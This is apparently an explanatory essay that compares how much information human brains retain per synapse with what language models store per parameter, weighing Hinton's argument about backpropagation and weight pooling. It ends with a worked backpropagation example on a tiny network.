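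Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, argue that the pattern of connections between neurons may hold far more information than the strengths of those connections. In their model, a network repeatedly removes synapses that no memory uses and grows new ones at random sites, keeping those that prove useful. Their smallest example starts with 49 connections and works equally well with 28. The process is slow because the brain would have to replay a memory repeatedly while useful synapses accumulate. These figures are maximums, and nobody has measured how much of the wiring in a human brain reflects learning rather than growth and chance.

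Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing patterns*, question whether it makes sense to assign bits to single synapses. They object that dividing a network's capacity by its number of synapses treats them all as equal and independent. Using a version of the Hopfield network, they calculated how much information groups of connections jointly hold about a stored pattern, and found that a group holds more than the total its connections hold individually. Similarly, the sum or difference of two numbers alone reveals little about either number, but the sum and difference together determine both.

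A study of isolated synapses could therefore underestimate what a network stores. But joint storage still has a physical limit, because a group of synapses cannot hold more bits than its possible combinations of states allow. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) makes the related point that although newer Hopfield networks can have exponentially many stable states, this doesn't mean their connections can store an exponential amount of arbitrary data.

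### From one synapse to a petabyte

An estimate of the whole brain's storage capacity multiplies the bits per synapse by the number of synapses, which is uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* explains that published estimates of that number differ because people and brain regions differ and because researchers count in different ways. Most fall between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8 quadrillion bits, or about 350 terabytes. This probably overstates the number of synapses, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only a handful of inputs each. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and at 7,000 synapses each they would have 110 trillion, close to the 100 trillion that Hinton uses.

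At 100 trillion synapses, the estimates come to the following totals:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per synapse | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes in rat hippocampus | 4.1–4.7 | 51–59 terabytes |
| Sizes in several mammals | 2–3 | 25–38 terabytes |
| Two size groups in mouse visual cortex | at most 1 | at most 12.5 terabytes |
| Wiring pattern | up to 3–5 | up to 38–63 terabytes |
| Gardner's limit for a perceptron | 2 | 25 terabytes |
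| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.7 terabytes |

With 1,000 trillion synapses, every total would be ten times larger. Collins and Jin start from that higher count and from 5 to 10 bits per synapse for strength and wiring combined. They then divide by ten to allow for redundancy, which leaves about one bit per synapse, or roughly 100 terabytes for the brain. Without that division, the top of their range would exceed 1,000 terabytes.

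The Salk Institute, where several of Bartol's co-authors work, popularized the petabyte figure when it publicized the 4.7-bit result in 2016. Reaching a petabyte requires the highest synapse counts and generous rounding, since even 1,000 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would store only 590 terabytes, and 100 trillion would store 59 terabytes. Other writers have since repeated the petabyte figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses it for the cortex and cites "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", which confuses bits with states.

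In the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski also said that the brain can store ten times more information than researchers had thought. But according to Practical Neurology's *innovations in neuroscience*, researchers had assumed one or two bits per synapse, and 4.7 bits is between two and five times that.

A trillion-parameter model could hold 250 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, and even the lowest total in the table is about seven times that. Constant overwriting could reduce the brain's capacity, but a lack of storage space is unlikely to be why people know fewer facts than chatbots.

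### Is one synapse worth one parameter?

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. A parameter count includes every weight, even those close to zero, while a synapse count leaves out places where a synapse could have formed but didn't. Including those potential sites would make the brain's count four to eight times larger, on Stepanyants and colleagues' figures. A synapse count can also exceed the number of connections, because two neurons may share several synapses, whereas a weight in an artificial network stands for the whole connection between two units. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 1,960 synapses in 1,735 connections, so this correction is small.

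Digital models can also reuse their parameters. A language model applies the same weights to every token in its input, so what it learns from a word in one position is available in every position. The brain has no known way to copy strengths from one set of synapses to another. It needs different synapses to detect the same edge in different parts of the visual field, and it may store much the same knowledge many times. This would lower its knowledge per connection even if its learning algorithm were excellent.

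Neurons are also more complicated than the units of an artificial network. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of a rat's cortical neuron would respond to random input at its synapses. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the simulation closely. Without NMDA receptors in the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors respond especially strongly when neighboring synapses are active together, so a branch of a dendrite can behave somewhat like a separate unit.

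Human neurons appear to be more complex still. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli et al., 2026) turned the approach into a score, the Functional Complexity Index, which measures how hard a neuron is for an artificial network to imitate. The study compared 12 human neurons with 12 from rats. The human neurons scored higher, mainly because of their extensive dendrites and more reactive synapses. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reports this as evidence that human abilities may come from the structure of single cells as well as from their number.

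But a neuron that is hard to imitate may not do anything useful with its complexity. A transistor's exact behavior depends on temperature, stray currents and manufacturing flaws, and a network trained to predict all of it might need to be large, even though a digital circuit uses the transistor only as a switch. Much of a neuron's complexity could likewise be a by-product of how cells work. Measuring how well a network imitates a neuron cannot settle this. To show that the complexity is useful, researchers would have to find that animals learn or perform worse when dendrites lose their complex responses while the rest of the neuron works normally.

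Even if a neuron's complexity is useful, it would mostly add computing power, and would add memory only where learning can change it. Genes and development largely determine a dendrite's shape, and a compact set of equations describes how it responds, so a neuron that takes a deep network to imitate need not store as many learned numbers as that network. The main exception is that a synapse's effect depends on its location and neighboring synapses, which gives the wiring more ways to store information. One synapse could be worth considerably more than one parameter for computation, but for storing facts, treating them as equal is probably reasonable to within a factor of ten or so, since estimates run from 0.14 to about 10 bits per synapse, against about 2 bits per parameter.

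## How much people are measured to remember

The best-known estimate of how much a person remembers is about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, from the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 paper "How Much Do People Remember?" More recent work on vocabulary, picture memory and the speed of human behavior is broadly compatible with his figure. Even under generous assumptions, a person learns a few tens of billions of bits in a lifetime.

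### Landauer's two bits per second

Earlier estimates had started from the brain's hardware. John von Neumann, for example, arrived at 10²⁰ bits by estimating the number of nerve impulses in a lifetime. Landauer started from what people could show they had learned. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) compares Landauer's approach to measuring a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future.

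Landauer reanalyzed experiments, some his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory could help. Because people can guess some answers without having seen the material, Landauer often compared their scores with those of a group that had not studied it, and counted only the difference. He then divided the bits remembered by the time spent studying.

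The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years is awake for about 1.5 billion seconds, which at that rate gives 3 billion bits. Merkle puts the lifetime total at "somewhat over" a billion bits and thinks this estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Some teaching materials attribute an estimate of a trillion bits or more to Landauer, which is at least a thousand times too high.

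Converting test scores into bits is the difficult step. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain that Landauer imagined the brain storing a random code for each picture. The codes have to be long enough that a new picture rarely matches an old one by accident. A 10-bit code has only 1,024 possible values, so most new pictures would look familiar to someone who had stored a thousand this way. Landauer arrived at 10 to 14 bits per picture. For words, he estimated the vocabulary of Stanford students from a dictionary study and allowed 30 to 50 bits per word. All his methods gave a total of around a billion bits.

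The brain's real code could be shorter than Landauer's or much longer. Mollica and Piantadosi also mention Hunter's detailed 1988 critique. Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities", and how much people remember is the quantity Hinton's argument needs.

### Ten thousand pictures

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, over five days. The students then looked at 160 pairs, each with one photograph from the set and one new one, and chose the more familiar. They made 27.2 errors on average, so they were right 83% of the time.

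Guessing alone would give 50%, so for every wrong guess there was probably a lucky one. Standing therefore subtracted twice the number of errors. With S pictures shown, T test pairs and E errors, the number of pictures retained is:

M = S × (T − 2E) / T = 10,000 × (160 − 54.4) / 160 = 6,600

Students retained a higher percentage of the items in smaller sets. They retained about 770 of 1,000 ordinary photographs and 880 of 1,000 striking ones, but only 615 of 1,000 words. Standing found no upper limit, because the number retained kept rising with the number shown.

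At Landauer's 10 to 14 bits per picture, 6,600 pictures come to between 66,000 and 92,000 bits. The students had looked at photographs for 50,000 seconds, so they learned 1.3 to 1.8 bits per second.

*Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* raises the objection that the two pictures in such a pair were usually very different, so a student could have chosen correctly after storing only a brief description, such as "a dog on a lawn". Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) made the test harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* by making some of the alternatives similar. Their participants viewed 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then had to pick out the objects they had seen from pairs. They were right 92% of the time when the other object was completely different, 88% when it was a different object of the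 same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in another state or pose, so they must have stored more than a brief description.

Mollica and Piantadosi report that these results correspond to about 13.8 bits per object. That makes 34,500 bits in all, or 1.7 bits per second. The agreement with Landauer is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both calculations assume the same kind of hypothetical code. The estimate also covers only the information needed to tell a picture from others, and describing what the person remembers about it could take far more. Brady and colleagues said they were raising "only the lower bound of what is possible", as The Psychologist reported.

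Other findings suggest that picture tests can make memory look larger than it is. *Keeping it real*, a review of research on visual memory, notes that some other tests indicate a more modest capacity, although the memories people have are no less detailed. Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski found that the large capacity depends on the pictures having meaning, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful*. Someone who already knows what boats look like may need to store only what is unusual about a particular boat, so counting all the detail in the picture could overstate how much they learned.

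### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning it. For example, if the words of a sentence could be grouped into phrases in 16 equally likely ways, a fluent speaker who knows the right grouping has 4 bits of information about that sentence's grammar.

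| Kind of knowledge | Basis of the best guess | Best guess, in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Sounds of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | 111 textbook sentences | 697 | 134–1,394 |
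| Total | | 12.5 million | 0.8–40.8 million |

The total is about 1.5 megabytes, and word meanings make up 96% of it. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a small region in a space of several hundred dimensions, where similar words lie close together. Learning a word narrows down its position by about 1 bit along each dimension. They take the number of dimensions from earlier studies, which put it between 100 and 500. There is no accepted theory of meaning to check this against. The lowest estimate assumes instead that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to work out which word goes with each.

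In an experiment on word frequency, 251 people judged which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of their answers were right. People would score about that well if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word.

Spread over 18 years, 12.5 million bits is about 1,900 bits a day, or 16 minutes of learning a day at Landauer's rate. The whole language would make up little more than 1% of his billion bits. But the 12.5 million figure leaves out tone of voice, the accents of people one knows, and the conventions of conversation. It also leaves out which words tend to follow others, which is what a language model trains to predict. Counting these would raise the figure, though nobody knows by how much.

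Estimates of a person's general knowledge are cruder. Wolff (2016), in *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge*, supposes that the everyday things people know roughly make up for what they don't know in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A person's knowledge would then be about the size of the encyclopedia, which fits on two CDs when compressed. Two full CDs hold about 10 billion bits, ten times Landauer's total, but Wolff guessed what people know rather than testing it.

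### Ten bits per second

Another approach is to ask how fast information can enter a person's memory. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human perception, thought and action all run at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so for a typist they count which keys are pressed but not how hard. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second.

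The rate is similar when people only look and memorize, so slow fingers don't explain the limit. One champion inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes 65 bits, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. The record holder in a memory contest with binary digits learned 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Another contestant memorized a shuffled deck of cards, which contains 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second.

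A billion seconds is about 48 years of waking life. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in at most 10 billion bits in that time, or 1.25 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister more generously assume that someone learns at this rate day and night for 100 years, and get about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. To cover anything the brain has from birth, they add at most 6 billion bits, the total in the genome's 3 billion bases.

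The figure of 10 is a round number, and Zheng and Meister's table of published measurements includes higher rates: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. Using these would raise the ceiling about fourfold. A 1970 report described a woman who seemed to remember images of 10,000 random dots well enough to combine one with another she saw on a different day. Zheng and Meister put her rate at about 100 bits per second but doubt the report because no supporting study has appeared since.

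A more basic objection is that the measure leaves out most of what the body does. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei pointed out that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. Similarly, Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that when someone solves a Rubik's cube, the measure counts the decision to turn one face but not the grip, joint movements or corrections by touch that carry it out. Jiang adds that a faster stream of thought could exist inside the brain without showing in behavior, and considers its size an open question.

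These objections matter less for memory than for movement. The signals that stop someone from falling are useful only for a moment, so the brain doesn't need to keep most of them. It does keep the skill of balancing, which could contain much less information than the signals it was learned from.

Zheng and Meister also consider whether people learn a great deal unconsciously. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganized. The kittens saw only about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientations, and learning which 40 takes about 2 bits. But this is unusually simple to learn. Recognizing hundreds of faces also depends on visual experience, and would take more than a few bits.

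### Forgetting and unreported knowledge

Multiplying a learning rate by a lifetime also assumes that people keep what they learn. Furman, Dorfman and colleagues (2007) tested this in *They saw a movie* with something closer to ordinary experience. Participants watched a 27-minute sitcom episode without being told to remember it, and different groups answered 77 questions about it after different delays. After allowing for guessing, Furman and colleagues estimated that people remembered 56% of the episode after three hours, 39% after three weeks, 25% after three months and 19% after nine months.

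Nine months later, people had therefore forgotten about two-thirds of what they remembered after three hours. If people forgot Landauer's materials at the same rate, the 3 billion bits from a lifetime at 2 bits per second would shrink to about 1 billion. This is only a rough illustration, because Furman and colleagues consider it impossible to measure their participants' memories in bits. Differences in effort also lower the estimate, since Standing told his students to concentrate throughout and few people do that in daily life.

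Other omissions push it up. People can often recognize something they can't recall, so the kind of test matters. Furman's participants recalled fewer answers unaided as the months passed, but after nine months they were still right more than 80% of the time when they recognized an answer with high confidence. Even recognition tests can miss memories. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (2017), Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz showed pictures for half a second each to people who were attending to words printed over them. In a surprise test, the participants recognized the pictures substantially more often than chance.

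Motor skill is probably a larger omission. As Merkle notes, Landauer did not measure how many bits a person learns by learning to ride a bicycle, and no one has a good way to do so. A pianist knows how hard to strike each key, how to time the fingers and how to correct errors by ear, but could put very little of this into words. Much of perception is also hard to put into words, such as how to tell a friend's voice from a stranger's. Practical know-how, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is seriously ill, is hard to capture with questions too. All of this is retained knowledge, so Landauer's figure is too low as a total for everything a person has learned, even if it is about right for what people can recall or recognize.

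The behavioral estimates would have to omit an enormous amount for the true figure to come close to the brain's physical capacity. Synapse sizes suggest that the brain can hold roughly 500 trillion bits. That is 500,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits and about 10,000 times Zheng and Meister's total of roughly 5 gigabytes, even though their total assumes a century of learning without sleep. A trillion-parameter language model can hold about 2 trillion bits, which is far more than the behavioral estimates for a person but far less than the capacity suggested by synapse sizes.

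## Knowledge per connection, calculated, and what could explain the difference

A language model can store up to 200,000 times as much information per connection as a person appears to retain. But it was trained on about 5 million times as much text per connection, so the difference is poor evidence that backpropagation is the better learning algorithm. The brain's storage capacity per connection is probably about the same as the model's or slightly higher.

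### Three versions of the ratio

Landauer estimated that a person remembers about a billion bits. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. In experiments with invented biographies, small language models stored 2 bits per parameter, 200,000 times as much.

| What is compared | Brain | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge | 0.00001 bits per synapse | up to 2 bits per parameter | Model ahead by up to 200,000 |
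| Storage capacity | 4.1–4.7 bits per synapse | 2–3.6 bits per parameter | Brain ahead by 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Hinton's impressions | One person's knowledge in 100 trillion connections | 1,000 times as much in 1 trillion connections | Model ahead by 100,000 |

Hinton's round numbers agree well with the calculation. If a person knows a billion bits, a model that knows a thousand times as much holds a trillion bits. With a trillion parameters, that is 1 bit per parameter, which is within the measured capacity. A model of that size could not know 5,000 times as much, at least as separate facts, because it would have to store 5 bits per parameter.

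The capacity figures for the brain come from the sizes of synapses in rats. If each synapse can store only 0.14 bits, as in a Hopfield network, the model can store 14 to 26 times as much per connection. Either the brain or the model could therefore have the higher capacity per connection, but no plausible estimate puts the difference close to a factor of 200,000.

The figure of 200,000 is also biased in the model's favor, because it compares what people actually know with the most that small networks could store. A frontier model has probably stored fewer bits per parameter than that maximum.

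### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Original value | Alternative | Model's lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's retained knowledge | 2 trillion bits | 14 billion bits, the estimate for Wikipedia and English textbooks | 1,400 |
| Person's retained knowledge | 1 billion bits | 30 billion bits, from a century of learning without sleep | 6,700 |
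| Synapses that hold the knowledge | 100 trillion | 10 trillion, if nine-tenths do other work | 20,000 |
| Model's bits per parameter | 2 | 3.6, as for random strings | 360,000 |
| Synapses in the brain | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 2 million |

The result depends most on how much knowledge the model stores. Fourteen billion bits is almost certainly too low for a frontier model, whose knowledge also covers programming languages, other human languages and a lot of trivia. But the true figure could be anywhere between 14 billion and 2 trillion bits.

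Making all three changes that favor the brain at once reduces the model's lead to about fivefold. This is an extreme case because it assumes that a person has far more knowledge than anyone has measured and stores all of it in a tenth of the synapses. The third premise of Hinton's argument, that models store more knowledge per connection, therefore seems to hold for knowledge that tests can measure. It is less certain for motor skill and perception, which nobody knows how to measure in bits.

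To match 2 bits per parameter, a person would have to retain 200 trillion bits. In a life of two billion seconds, that means learning 100,000 bits every second, awake or asleep, and forgetting none. Landauer's subjects learned about 2 bits per second.

### What a perfect learner would score

The fourth premise is that the learning algorithm causes the difference. One way to test this is to imagine a person with the best possible learning algorithm, who remembers everything in every sentence they hear or read.

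By adulthood, a person has encountered roughly 200 million tokens. At about 1 bit per character and four characters per token, each token carries about 4 bits, for a total of 800 million bits. Even if a perfect learner stored all of them, its 100 trillion synapses would hold an average of 0.000008 bits each. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter would still hold 250,000 times as much per connection.

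So anyone who learns from a human amount of language with a human number of synapses will have a low score per synapse, and the score would be just as low if the brain used backpropagation.

A fairer test of a learning algorithm is the share of the available information that it retains. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens:

| | Person at 18 | Model |
|---|---|---|
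| Tokens met | 200 million | 10 trillion |
| Information in them, at 4 bits per token | 800 million bits | 40 trillion bits |
| Information per connection | 0.000008 bits | 40 bits |
| Retained knowledge | 250 million bits, from all experience | at most 2 trillion bits |
| Share retained | at most 31% | at most 5% |

The estimate that a person retains 250 million bits assumes that they learn at Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second for 16 hours a day from birth, which gives about 760 million bits in 18 years. It also assumes that they forget two-thirds of what they learn, as people did with the sitcom episode. The 31% figure requires a further assumption, that everything they retained came through words, which is certainly false. But the person's figure would still exceed the model's maximum of 5% if more than about a sixth of what they retained came through words.

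Other choices put the model ahead again. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that knowledge of English, without any knowledge of the world, amounts to 12.5 million bits, which would be only 1.6% of the total. By contrast, a model that had retained only the 14 billion bits in Wikipedia and the textbooks would have kept less than 0.04%.

The figure of 4 bits per token is also crude. It counts every choice of wording as information, although a good learner has no reason to remember most of these choices. It also ignores duplicated passages, which are common in web text, so the model probably saw less than 40 trillion bits of new information. The assumptions are too uncertain for the calculation to show that people learn better from text, but it does show that people could retain a larger share of what they read and hear despite the model's lead of 200,000 per connection.

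### The information that comes through the eyes

A defender of Hinton could reply that people learn from much more than text. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, estimated in 2022 that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits per second after the retina has compressed the image. That adds up to about 10 quadrillion bits by age 30. Storing 1% of that stream over a lifetime would be enough to fill 100 trillion synapses with 2 bits each.

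Counted this way, a person who remembers a billion bits has retained one ten-millionth of what they saw, far less than the model's 5%. One could argue that a brain with an excellent learning algorithm would have learned more from so much data.

The weakness of this reply is that most visual input is repetitive. A person who looks at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits, nearly all of which they could have predicted from the first second. Storing them would waste synapses. Text is less repetitive because people have already selected what was worth writing down. Nobody knows how many of the bits that reach the brain are both new and worth keeping, so we can't calculate what share of those it retains.

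Cannell used such figures to compare brains with artificial networks, and proposed that successful ones have storage capacity roughly proportional to the total information they take in. He reasoned that a general-purpose learner should have room for about as much data as it receives, because in the worst case it may have to store all of it.

He estimates that the human brain has a capacity of a quadrillion bits, from 200 trillion synapses at about 5 bits each, and receives 10 quadrillion bits of input. For Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind introduced in 2022, he estimates 2 trillion bits of capacity and 10 trillion bits of input. For GPT-3, the figures are 3 trillion and 5 trillion. By this measure, the brain isn't oversized for its data, since its input exceeds its capacity, as it does for both language models.

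However, the fit is loose. By Cannell's figures, a cat's brain has about as much capacity as input, while a honey bee takes in 100 times its capacity and a roundworm 1,000 times. He also assumes that every parameter stores the full 16 or 32 bits that the computer uses to represent it. If each parameter stores only 2 bits, as experiments have found, Chinchilla's capacity falls to 140 billion bits, and its input is 70 times that.

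Language is the hardest case for the rule. Cannell assigns about a tenth of the brain to it, with a capacity of 100 trillion bits, but estimates that the words a person has encountered by age 30 contain only about 60 billion bits. The language areas would have more than 1,000 times the capacity they need. He answers that these areas also receive signals from the other senses, so 60 billion bits is probably an unrealistic minimum. That is reasonable, but whether capacity matches input then depends on which inputs are counted.

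If Cannell is right, the brain has so many synapses because it has so much to see, hear and feel, so dividing the number of facts a person knows by the number of synapses will always give a tiny result. But his rule is about how much a network could store, and doesn't predict how much of that capacity it fills.

### More text and spare synapses

Besides a better algorithm, the most obvious explanation for the model's lead is that it read more text. In the example above, the model read 50,000 times as much text as the person and had a hundredth of the connections, so it read 5 million times as much text per connection. It retained at most 200,000 times as much knowledge per connection. The difference in reading is therefore more than large enough to explain the lead, even if the model learns much less from each additional token.

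The quality of the text also helps. In the discussion that MIT CBMM recorded in 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the internet a "massive human-curated artifact" containing more information than any of the panelists could comprehend. A model learns from what billions of people have already worked out and written down, whereas a person has to discover much of what they know.

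Spare capacity in the brain is the other side of the same explanation. Hinton made this point long before he changed his mind about backpropagation. Hinton, in *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, a set of lecture slides from 2014, wrote that "synapses are much cheaper than training cases", since a person has 100 trillion synapses and lives for about a billion seconds. (He now says two billion.)

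Hinton also suggested in his slides how a brain could benefit from having so many more synapses than experiences. A network with far more connections than examples can easily fit every example it has seen and still do badly on new ones. Strong random noise in the neurons' activity guards against this, because the network can no longer rely on any one connection being exactly right. Hinton compared the effect to averaging the answers of many different networks, but with much less hardware. He thought this might be a good reason for neurons to send random spikes instead of precise values. A brain that learned this way would spread each thing it knows over many synapses, and its low knowledge per connection would be a side effect of learning well from little data.

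In the 2014 slides, Hinton set out to show how the brain might carry out backpropagation. He had the same two numbers, the count of synapses and the seconds in a life, and saw no sign in them that the brain used a worse algorithm. His more recent view is roughly that the brain has to learn from few experiences with many connections, while backpropagation has to learn from many examples with few connections. An algorithm could be the best available for one of these problems and mediocre for the other.

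Still, backpropagation can fill a network close to its capacity, which is a real achievement. Some simple local learning rules cannot, including the one used in Hopfield networks. We do not know whether the brain's rule could, because no human brain has ever been given enough facts to approach its capacity.

Many synapses do things other than store facts, but this cannot explain much of the difference on its own. Vision alone takes up roughly a quarter of the human cortex, and large areas deal with movement, touch and hearing. If only one synapse in ten stores facts, the model's lead per connection falls from 200,000 times to 20,000 times, and if only one in a hundred does, it falls to 2,000 times. Some of a model's parameters also do other things, such as handle grammar.

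### Copies that pool what they learn

The other part of Hinton's explanation is that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. In the abstract of his November 2023 lecture, he gave this as the reason GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and listed backpropagation as a separate advantage.

Pooling works because the copies start with the same weights. Each copy reads a different batch of text and calculates a change to each connection. The copies then average their changes for each connection and all apply the result, so they remain identical and each learns from every batch. People can't do this, because one person's synaptic changes would be useless in another's brain.

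Hinton compares the exchange with ordinary speech. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his Hobart lecture, he said that two digital agents can share a billion bits by averaging their connection strengths, whereas a sentence conveys about 100 bits. That is a factor of 10 million. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said on a podcast that models with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to convey that much.

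These figures measure how much data the copies send each other, which is far more than they learn. Suppose each round of averaging covers 10 million tokens of text, which contain 40 million bits at 4 bits per token. The copies calculate their changes from that text, so the changes cannot contain more new information about the world than the text does, even if it takes a trillion bits to transmit them. If the model trains on 10 trillion tokens, it goes through a million such rounds. It can retain at most 2 trillion bits, so it retains an average of at most 2 million bits per round.

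Two million bits is still equivalent to 20,000 sentences, and every copy absorbs them at once. So Hinton is right that digital models have an enormous advantage in sharing what they learn. On these assumptions, though, they share it at thousands of times a person's rate, whereas he wrote "millions" in his abstract for the University of Bristol.

Pooling is also hard to separate from exposure. One copy could read all the batches in turn, save the proposed changes, and average them itself. It would end up with the same weights and the same knowledge, but a training run that takes 10,000 copies three months would take a single copy 2,500 years. Pooling therefore explains how a model can get through trillions of tokens in a practical amount of time, but it doesn't add to what the model learns from each token.

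Pooling doesn't depend on backpropagation either, because identical digital copies could average the changes proposed by any learning rule, including a local one. If pooling is the main reason that chatbots know so much, that strengthens Hinton's conclusion that AI will outpace people, because brains can do nothing comparable, but it weakens the premise that the algorithm is the cause.

### Huszár's objection and few-shot learning

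Hinton presented his case in several talks in Cambridge in May 2023. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes one of them, a public lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence".

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, responded that month. One of his objections was that people learn from far less data than language models do. If learning algorithms are judged by data efficiency, the brain's seems much better, and the number of facts per connection is irrelevant.

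The best reply to Huszár comes from Hinton's remarks to the MIT CBMM panel that October, although Hinton was not addressing him. Hinton said people had been comparing a neural network that starts out knowing nothing with an MIT undergraduate, who has a very rich prior from years of earlier learning. When a large language model that has already trained on a lot of text is given a new task, he said, "there's not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency". Such a model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning.

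This is a good answer to anyone who thinks neural networks always need thousands of examples, but it is a weaker defense of backpropagation because it leaves out nearly all the data that made the last few examples sufficient. The model acquired its prior from trillions of tokens, while the undergraduate built theirs from a few hundred million, with help from the senses and whatever evolution supplied.

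Few-shot learning also leaves the model's connections unchanged. Backpropagation produced the network that has this ability, but it plays no part when the model adjusts its answers to the examples it is given. Developers who use backpropagation to teach a model a new fact usually need to show it the fact many times, as in the biography experiments, whereas a person can often remember a new neighbor's name and job after hearing them once or twice.

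## How backpropagation and brain-like rules assign credit

Backpropagation calculates how every connection affects a network's error, using about as much computation as two extra forward passes. Random trial and error needs more trials the larger the network is, so it is far too slow to train a large model from scratch. Researchers have invented local learning rules that a brain could more plausibly use. On image recognition, the best of these now come within one or two percentage points of backpropagation, but those tested on language models do much worse.

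### Backpropagation with eight connections

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Each unit connects to both units in the next layer, which makes eight connections. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. An output unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and the weights are those in the table below. In the forward pass, the first hidden unit computes 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the second computes −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1. The outputs are then 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1.

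If the correct outputs are 1 and 2, the first output is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, so the errors are 1 and −1. The loss, defined here as half the sum of the squared errors, is 1.

The backward pass works out how the loss depends on each hidden unit. The first hidden unit feeds the two outputs with weights 0.5 and 1, so its error is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5. The minus sign means that the loss would fall if this unit were more active. The second hidden unit's error is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. In matrix notation, the forward pass computes y = W₂h and the backward pass computes δ = W₂ᵀe, where h is the hidden activity, e the output errors and δ the hidden errors. W₂ᵀ is the transpose of W₂, the same weights with rows and columns swapped, because the errors travel through the same connections in the opposite direction. (If a hidden unit's total had been negative, the algorithm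 would set its error to zero, because a small change in its input would not affect the outputs.)

The gradient for each connection is the activity at its start times the error at its end. For the connection from the second input to the second hidden unit, that is 2 × 2 = 4. The update subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight, in this case 0.01 times the gradient:

| Connection | Weight | Gradient | New weight |
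|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.005 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | −1 | 2 | −1.02 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Hidden 1 to output 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Hidden 2 to output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Hidden 1 to output 2 | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |
| Hidden 2 to output 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.99 |

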